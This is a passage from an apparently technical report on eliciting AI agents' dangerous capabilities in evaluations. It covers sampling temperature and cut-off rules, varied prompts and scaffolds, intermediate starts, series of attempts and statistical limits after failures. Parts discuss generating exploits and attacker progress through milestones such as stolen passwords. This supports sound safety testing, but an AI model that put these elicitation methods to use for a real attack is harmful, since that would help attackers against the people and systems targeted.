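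According to Banayeeanzade and colleagues, whom Fithian and colleagues cite, a few good tokens have most of the probability at each step, while other good tokens are mixed with bad ones among thousands of unlikely options. Raising the temperature can't make those other good tokens more likely without also making the bad ones more likely.

Across this benchmark and two others, the original model failed all 200 attempts at each of 600 problems at temperature 0.8. The retrained model solved 244 of these within 200 attempts. The original model would have solved some of those 244 with another 200 attempts, but the retrained model failed on only 37 problems that the original had solved. Two hundred independent failures on a problem put the original model's success rate below 1.5% at those settings, but they didn't show that the model was far from being able to solve it.

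Retraining slightly lowered the success rate of single attempts on HumanEval+, from 75.7% to 73.5%. It also requires access to the model's weights and produces a different model, whose successes don't count as the original's.

### Choosing a varied few from many samples

Another approach is to draw many samples at ordinary settings and keep a few that differ from one another. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) treats each response as an arrow whose direction represents its meaning and whose length represents how likely the model was to write it. The method favours sets of arrows that span a large volume. A near-copy of a response already in the set adds little volume because the two arrows point in almost the same direction.

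On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this produced more varied sets of ten solutions but did not solve more problems. At least one of the ten was correct for 91.5% of problems, compared with 92.5% for ordinary sampling at its best temperature. With the strongest preference for variety, the share of correct solutions fell from 68% to 50%.

Selection helps when checking each attempt takes a long time. If a model writes 400 possible exploits and an expert needs an hour to test each one, testing ten different exploits is a better use of ten hours than testing ten versions of the same idea. But if a program has already tested all 400 and every one failed, selecting ten of them won't find one that works.

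Selection also can't find an answer that isn't among the samples. In another experiment, the models turned ambiguous questions into database queries, and the samples covered at most 42% of the valid interpretations on average. The selected queries covered about half of the valid interpretations found in the samples.

If testers check only the samples they selected for being unusual, the zero-success formula doesn't apply. Ten failures in ten random attempts would give an upper limit of 26% on the success rate, but selected samples can succeed more or less often than random ones.

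For agents, carrying out an attempt usually takes far more resources than scoring it, so selecting among finished attempts saves little. Testers could instead sample many short plans and have the agent carry out a few that differ from each other.

### When one bad token can spoil a long attempt

Sampling software often removes unlikely tokens before each random draw. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until they cover a set share of the probability. Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) proposes a rule with no number to set, which keeps every token whose probability is at least the chance that two random draws would pick the same token.

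Roush and colleagues tested these rules with a Qwen3.5-9B agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also counted how many tokens each rule kept per step when ten other models wrote long texts:

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Median number kept at temperature 1 and 2 | Solved at 1.0 | Solved at 1.5 | Solved at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | All, all | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k (50) | The 50 most likely | About 50, about 50 | 37% | 3% | 0% |
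| Top-p (0.9) | The fewest that cover 90% of the probability | 2, about 90,000 | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Min-p (0.1) | At least a tenth as likely as the top token | 1, 14 | 35% | 50% | 16% |
| P-less | At least as likely as two random draws are to match | 1, 21 | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Top-nσ (1) | Score within one standard deviation of the top score | 1, 1 | 36% | 45% | 51% |

At temperature 1, the choice of sampling rule made little difference. At higher temperatures, agents with top-p or top-k almost always failed, because a single stray character can make a command unreadable. At temperature 1.5, top-p agents wrote 6.6 malformed commands per attempt and top-k agents wrote 15, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ agents. At 2.0, the scaffold ended the attempts of agents with loose rules after three to nine steps.

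Results on short problems are therefore a poor guide to the best temperature for an agent. Fithian and colleagues got the highest coverage on short programs at a temperature of 2.6, while Roush and colleagues found that agents solved nothing at 2.0 with several common rules. The studies used different models and measures, but the contrast fits the example above, in which the best temperature was lower for the longer plan. High temperatures don't make every agent fail, since Gemma-4-31B solved 49% to 55% of tasks at 1.5 with every rule.

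The strict rules may keep success rates high at temperature 2.0 mainly because they allow little randomness. Top-nσ kept a median of one token at every temperature, so in at least half of the steps only one token could be chosen. Roush and colleagues measured how often the agents succeeded but not how much their attempts differed. The apparent gain from 36% to 51% with top-nσ disappeared on 100 new tasks, where the agent solved 46% at both temperatures.

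Forcing the software to keep at least two candidate tokens at every step, which allows more variation, lowered the success rate to as little as 22%. At temperature 2, malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per attempt.

A strict cut-off can also remove a rare plan completely. Suppose the first token of a plan has a 95% chance of starting a hopeless approach and a 5% chance of starting a workable one. At temperature 1, min-p at 0.1 removes every token with a probability below 9.5%, so the agent never tries the workable approach, however many attempts it makes. Top-p at 0.9 also removes it, because the more likely token already covers 95% of the probability. In the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, sampling at temperature 1 without a cut-off worked about as well as the other settings, so testers looking for rare successes may lose little by removing the cut-off at that temperature.

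The effect of temperature also depends on whether it is applied before or after the cut-off. SGLang and vLLM apply it before, so a higher temperature lets more tokens through. Llama.cpp, another program for running models, applies it after by default. On a benchmark of long structured documents, applying the top-p cut-off at temperature 1 and then a temperature of 1.5 raised the score from 1% to 25%. A record of "temperature 1.5, top-p 0.95" is therefore incomplete without the order.

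Before a long series of attempts, testers can run a few at each candidate temperature and count the malformed commands. A sharp rise in the count shows that the temperature is too high for the agent to use its tools reliably. Testers can use this check even when every attempt fails.

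## What do varied prompts, scaffolds and starting points add?

If the prompt, scaffold or environment blocks success, testers have to change it, because no sampling setting will help.

### Dividing sixty attempts

Suppose that under one in five of the conditions testers might choose, a model succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts, and under the others it never succeeds. The testers have sixty attempts and pick their conditions at random.

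If they use one condition throughout, they have a 20% chance of picking one that works, in which case sixty attempts will almost certainly include a success. If they use six conditions with ten attempts each, each condition produces at least one success with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.7^10), or 0.194. All six fail with probability (1 − 0.194)^6, or 0.27, so the chance of at least one success is 73%. If they pick a new condition for every attempt, each attempt has a 6% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.94^60, or 98%.

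The last column repeats the calculation for a task where the model succeeds in only 2% of attempts under the conditions that work:

| Conditions | Attempts per condition | Chance of any success (30% when unlocked) | Chance of any success (2% when unlocked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20% | 14% |
| 6 | 10 | 73% | 20% |
| 12 | 5 | 89% | 21% |
| 20 | 3 | 94% | 21% |
| 60 | 1 | 98% | 21% |

If a working condition succeeds on 30% of attempts, ten attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time, so most of the other fifty are wasted. If it succeeds on only 2%, ten attempts will include a success just 18% of the time. The main problem is then that sixty attempts are too few, and dividing them differently doesn't help much.

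Sixty conditions do best in both columns, but the table leaves out the work of setting up each condition. Suppose that setting one up takes as much work as five attempts and that the testers can do the equivalent of 120 attempts in total. At the 30% rate, twenty conditions with one attempt each give a 71% chance of success, twelve with five attempts each give 89%, and eight with ten attempts each give 82%.

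Testers may also run out of conditions that really differ. If their sixty prompts are ten rewordings of each of six ideas, and only the idea affects the result, the chance of success is 73%, not 98%.

Repeats also provide evidence about each condition. One failure under a prompt is compatible with any success rate up to 95%, while ten independent failures lower that limit to 26%. This matters if one condition is especially important, such as the prompt and tools that experts consider most likely to work. Without repeats, testers also can't tell real differences between conditions from chance.

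### What each change varies and costs

Each kind of change also alters what the success rate measures:

| Change | What it varies | Main cost | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | The description of the task | Checking that the meaning stays the same | Average success over those wordings |
| Other scaffolds or tools | How the model gets information and acts | Engineering and a trial of each scaffold | The model and scaffold together |
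| New environment instances | Data, file locations, network layout | Checking that each instance is solvable | Average success over that family of environments |
| Assigned strategies | The plan the agent starts with | Writing plans without giving away the solution | How well the agent carries out a supplied plan |
| Intermediate starts | Which steps are already complete | Building realistic starting states | Success on the remaining steps |
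| Notes from earlier attempts | What the agent knows about past failures | Running attempts one after another | Success of the whole series |

Rewording the prompt is the easiest of these, but it may not make much difference. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) added five kinds of text to mathematics and programming prompts for GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model. The share of problems solved within 40 attempts rose most when they added ideas directly relevant to the question. Rephrasings of the question helped less. Repeating the question word for word didn't help, and neither did adding unrelated ideas, such as flavours for baking recipes.

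In another test, the researchers generated 100 solutions to each of a set of short programming problems. Coverage was 82.1% with the original prompt and 82.6% when they assigned the model different roles, such as "mentor" or "innovator". Adding different problem-solving instructions raised coverage to 89.9% and made the solutions less alike. Some of those instructions may be better than the original prompt, so variety may not explain the whole gain. This hardly matters to testers who want to know whether any reasonable prompt works.

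Changing the scaffold can have a much larger effect, as the coding and CORE-Bench results showed, but it takes more work. A new scaffold may have a fault that makes every attempt fail, and testers could mistake those failures for evidence about the model. If sixty failed attempts are divided equally among six scaffolds and three of the scaffolds are broken, only thirty of the attempts tested the model. Testers can guard against this by first running each condition on an easier task that the model is known to solve. New tools also change what a result shows, because a success with internet access doesn't show what the model could do without it. The tools should therefore match those that the attacker in question could use.

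The main risk with new environment instances is that some are harder than others for reasons unrelated to the task. Running every prompt or scaffold on the same set of instances keeps the comparison fair while still varying the environment.

### Giving each attempt a different strategy

Testers can also vary the plan directly by telling the agent which approach to take on each attempt. This helps when an agent nearly always begins with the same dead end.

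Testers can get plans from the model itself. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared asking for one answer at a time with asking for all the answers in a single prompt. The single prompt covered the range of possible answers better, but quality fell as the list grew longer. Testers who ask for twenty plans at once should therefore check that the later ones make sense.

Asking for each plan separately may produce much the same plan again, even at a high temperature. In *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents, the agent writes a short strategy before it acts and keeps it throughout the attempt. The strategies stayed very similar even at a raised temperature, so the researchers generated 32 for each task and kept four. They started with the most typical one, then repeatedly added the candidate least similar to those already chosen, judged by their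 embeddings. The agent made eight attempts with each of the four.

In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, adding this selection step during training raised the final success rate on ALFWorld, the household simulation, from 79.0% to 87.9%. The rate on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, hardly changed (64.0% and 64.6%). The experiment doesn't show whether assigning the same strategies to an untrained model would help. Testers could use the selection step anyway, since it needs no training and takes little compute compared with full attempts. They should read the chosen plans, because embeddings are an imperfect guide to whether ideas differ.

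*UpSkill* trains the strategies into the model. Each prompt begins with a strategy number from 1 to 5, and training rewards answers that depend strongly on the number. At test time, the model makes one attempt with each number. On school mathematics problems, ordinary training for correctness raised Qwen 2.5-7B's coverage by 3.8% over the original model, and training with the extra reward raised it by 7.0%. The gains for Llama 3.1-8B were 2.8% and 3.6%. These figures may slightly overstate the gains, because the researchers tried several training settings, left out runs where training failed and highlighted the best results.

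In a smaller model already heavily trained for reasoning, ordinary training raised coverage by 5.2%, but training with the extra reward lowered it by 9.8%. The varied strategies also did not generally improve results on programming problems outside the training set. In a toy arithmetic task, they raised coverage with five attempts from 79% to 90% but cut single-attempt success from 79% to 39%. As with other retraining methods, the results don't count as the original model's.

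The test measures what the model can do alone if the model writes the plans, and what it can do with expert help if an expert writes them. Failures with good expert plans are stronger evidence of inability than failures without them, but a success with an expert plan doesn't show that an unskilled user could do the same. Testers should therefore report the two kinds of attempt separately.

### Starting partway through the task

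If every attempt stops at the same early step, testers can start some attempts after that step. In AISI's "Cooling Tower" simulation, for example, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Attempts that began with access to the industrial network would have tested the skills the simulation was meant to measure.

A success from an intermediate start doesn't show that the agent can do the whole task, because it skipped the first part. But failures from several intermediate starts can be strong evidence that the agent is unlikely to complete the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of a task with four milestones, where ten attempts at each milestone all fail. At 97.5% confidence, the upper limit on the chance of passing all four in a row is about 0.006%, which corresponds to 8.8% at each milestone. Forty failed attempts from the beginning would only give an upper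 limit of 8.8% for the whole task.

How far this result applies to a real attacker depends on what the attacker keeps after a failure. The paper calculates how many tries an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each attempt at a milestone as one try. If a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the forty failures give a limit of 169 tries (185 with a more exact calculation). If the attacker keeps every completed milestone, the limit is only 10. An attacker who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so the limit of 10 will often be more realistic.

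Both figures assume that the agent never does better in a real attack than it did from the prepared starting state. This could easily be false, because an agent that has worked its way to the third milestone may have seen file names, error messages and user habits that the testers left out of the prepared state. If at least one real attempt has reached that milestone, testers can check the assumption by saving the attempt's state at that point, including the agent's full history, and starting some attempts from there.

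The calculation also shows how to divide the attempts among the milestones. As the target risk gets very small, the most efficient test gives the same number of attempts to every milestone in the stretches that the agent would rarely complete within its allowed number of tries, and almost none to those in stretches it would nearly always complete. Testers have to choose the milestones and the number of attempts before they see any results, or the limits no longer hold.

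### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

A real attacker remembers what has failed. Testers can imitate this by giving the model a record of its earlier attempts and asking it to try something different.

In the dead-end example, an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts, so ten independent attempts have an 18% chance of at least one success. Suppose the agent is told about its first failure and then has a 50% chance of trying the better opening on each later attempt, which raises its success rate on those attempts to 20%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.8^9, or 87%.

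These attempts depend on one another by design, so testers need to treat each series as one unit, as they would a session without resets. If sixty attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a series succeeds is 14% for twenty separate series of three, 39% for six series of ten, and 95% for one series of sixty. Longer series are closer to what a determined attacker would do, but they leave fewer independent units.

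The limit applies only to series of the length tested. Two series of ten attempts are not equivalent to one of twenty, because the eleventh attempt in the longer series can draw on ten failures. To estimate coverage for five attempts, testers can use only the first five of each series, because later attempts had more information. If the attempts were independent, testers could use every possible group of five.

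Showing a model its earlier answers doesn't always help. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, compared independent attempts with series in which the model saw its earlier answers and had to give a different one. They tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning, for a total of eight configurations. Their score measures the range of distinct useful results in a set of attempts, such as code repairs that pass the tests and change different functions.

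| Task | Average change in score | Configurations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules | +16.0% | 6 of 8 |
| Searching for evidence | +8.3% | 8 of 8 |
| Finding bugs | +0.7% | 4 of 8 |
| Medical diagnosis | −7.9% | 1 of 8 |
| Repairing software | −11.5% | 0 of 8 |

In evidence search, a question may need several different passages, so later attempts can still find something new. In diagnosis, the first list may already contain the most plausible conditions, and asking for a different list pushes the model towards less likely ones. The share of correct diagnoses fell in all eight configurations.

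Asking for variety didn't always produce it either. In bug finding, the models wrote 32.6% fewer distinct tests on average when they were shown their earlier tests and told to use a new idea. Showing a model its earlier answers can lead it to copy them as well as avoid them.

The software result looks the most worrying for tests of agents. The number of different successful repairs fell, but the share of repairs that passed changed by at most about four percentage points in any configuration and rose in three, so the result doesn't show that the agents became less able to find any repair at all. The models also never found out whether their earlier answers had worked, whereas an attacker usually knows when an attack has failed.

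Agents can also share information while they work. In *ExComm* (2026), four agents attempt the same problem in parallel. After each step, one program compares their beliefs and sends corrections to agents that disagree about a fact. Another compares their plans and tells agents with overlapping plans to try something else.

Redirecting overlapping plans raised accuracy from 9.3% to 14.8% on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that can involve web searches and files. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it raised accuracy only from 71.4% to 72.5%. On the hardest GAIA level, the full system led independent agents by 5.8 percentage points with four agents and by 1.5 with eight. On the two easier levels, doubling the number of agents increased the lead from 8.2 to 12.6 points and from 2.3 to 8.1, so running more independent agents did not reliably reduce it.

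Sharing too much can remove almost all variety. The same study tested a method that combines all the agents' progress after each step and has them continue from the result. On a scale where 100 means no overlap in wording, that method's trajectories scored 4.2, compared with 60.5 for *ExComm*. Agents that exchange messages are linked whatever the method, so a failure by all four agents in a group counts as one failed group.

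### Why do the studies disagree?

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against varied prompts. It describes an entry to AIMO 3, a competition with 50 very difficult mathematics problems. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem up to eight times at temperature 1, and a weighted vote chose the final answer. Nitarach replaced some of the standard prompts with three others, which told the model to begin with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem first.

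The standard prompt alone solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Two mixtures in which the standard prompt was the most common solved 40 each, and an equal mixture of all four prompts solved 38. Each mixture ran only once, and all three results are within one standard deviation of the average, so they show no clear effect in either direction, although Nitarach concludes that more variety means worse performance.

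The paper's explanation is that a temperature of 1 already makes the attempts so different that varied prompts are redundant. It supports this with negative correlations between attempts at the same problem, calculated as

correlation = (v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Here v is the number of correct answers in N attempts, and p is v/N. Replacing v with Np reduces the formula to −1/(N − 1), so it gives −0.14 for any mix of successes and failures in eight attempts, and −0.5 for any mix in three. These correlations therefore provide no evidence about whether the attempts were independent.

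Two other results count against the redundancy explanation. If high temperature made varied prompts unnecessary, the prompts should have helped more at a lower temperature, but at 0.5 the equal mixture solved 36 problems and the standard prompt solved 38. These were single runs, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that varied prompts improved coverage on a set of programming problems at every temperature they tested.

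A better explanation is that the studies measure success differently. The right answer must be common to win a vote, but it only has to appear once to count towards coverage. Suppose the standard prompt never solves a certain problem and another prompt solves it 20% of the time. If four of eight attempts use the other prompt, the right answer appears at least once in 59% of cases. But it can never win more than half of the votes, because only four attempts can produce it. Wang and colleagues also found, through theory and experiments, that varied prompts help when any success counts and that the benefit can disappear under majority voting.

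The AIMO 3 results fit this pattern. The best vote in the study solved 42 of the 50 problems, but the competition's organisers estimate that the same model finds the right answer at least once for about 45.5 problems when given twenty attempts at each, and for about 49 when given a hundred. Nitarach accepts that the negative results apply to prompts combined with a vote and do not set a limit on what the model can solve. Varied prompts also had very little left to add, because the model could already solve about 49 of the problems with enough attempts.

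The benefit of varying prompts also depends on how good the standard prompt is. Suppose one prompt succeeds in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. The chance that 60 attempts all fail is 0.2% with the better prompt, 55% with the worse one, and 3% if each prompt is used for 30 attempts. Splitting the attempts is much safer than picking one prompt at random, which gives a 27% chance of complete failure, but worse than using the better prompt throughout. In the AIMO 3 study, each alternative prompt used alone scored below the standard prompt's average, so every replacement probably reduced accuracy somewhat.

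If every attempt in a dangerous-capability test has failed and the usual prompt's success rate is close to zero, using other sensible prompts for half of the attempts hardly reduces the chance of a success and could raise it a great deal. The case for variety is therefore stronger here than in a mathematics competition, although these studies tested ordinary tasks and mostly small or older models. The case is weaker when testers already know that one condition works better than the others, or when the variations are irrelevant to the task.

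### What to record

Other people can judge whether attempts were independent only if the testers publish more than the number of failures. A useful record has one row for each attempt, including any that crashed or that the testers excluded, with this information:

| What to record | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, scaffold version, tools and budget | Which attempts shared a condition |
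| The model version, the sampling settings the service applied, the seed and the cache settings | Whether attempts could be copies |
| The environment's seed or snapshot, and how the testers reset it | Whether attempts shared a layout or leftovers |
| Start and end times, the machine used and the order of attempts | Whether load, parallel runs or order affected results |
| Any plan, hint or record of earlier attempts the agent received, and who wrote it | Which attempts belong to one series, and how much help they had |
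| The starting state and how the testers produced it | Whether a real attempt could arrive in that state |
| The full trajectory, the score and the step where the attempt stopped | Whether the failures repeat each other |

For a dangerous task, testers may have to share the prompts and trajectories only with trusted reviewers. They can still publish labels showing which attempts shared a prompt, environment or series.

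Readers also need to know how the testers chose the conditions. If they drew twenty prompts at random from a list of two hundred, the results support a claim about that list. An engineer who writes twenty prompts one after another, changing each in response to the last failure, is running a single adaptive search, even if every attempt starts in a clean environment. The record should include the original list, the rule for choosing from it, and any conditions the testers tried and dropped.

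The order of the attempts also matters. If testers run all ten attempts with one scaffold on Monday morning and all ten with another on Tuesday night, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the scaffolds or from server load. Running the attempts from all conditions in a random order avoids this. It also makes carry-over easier to notice, because failures that follow a particular attempt will then affect several conditions at once.
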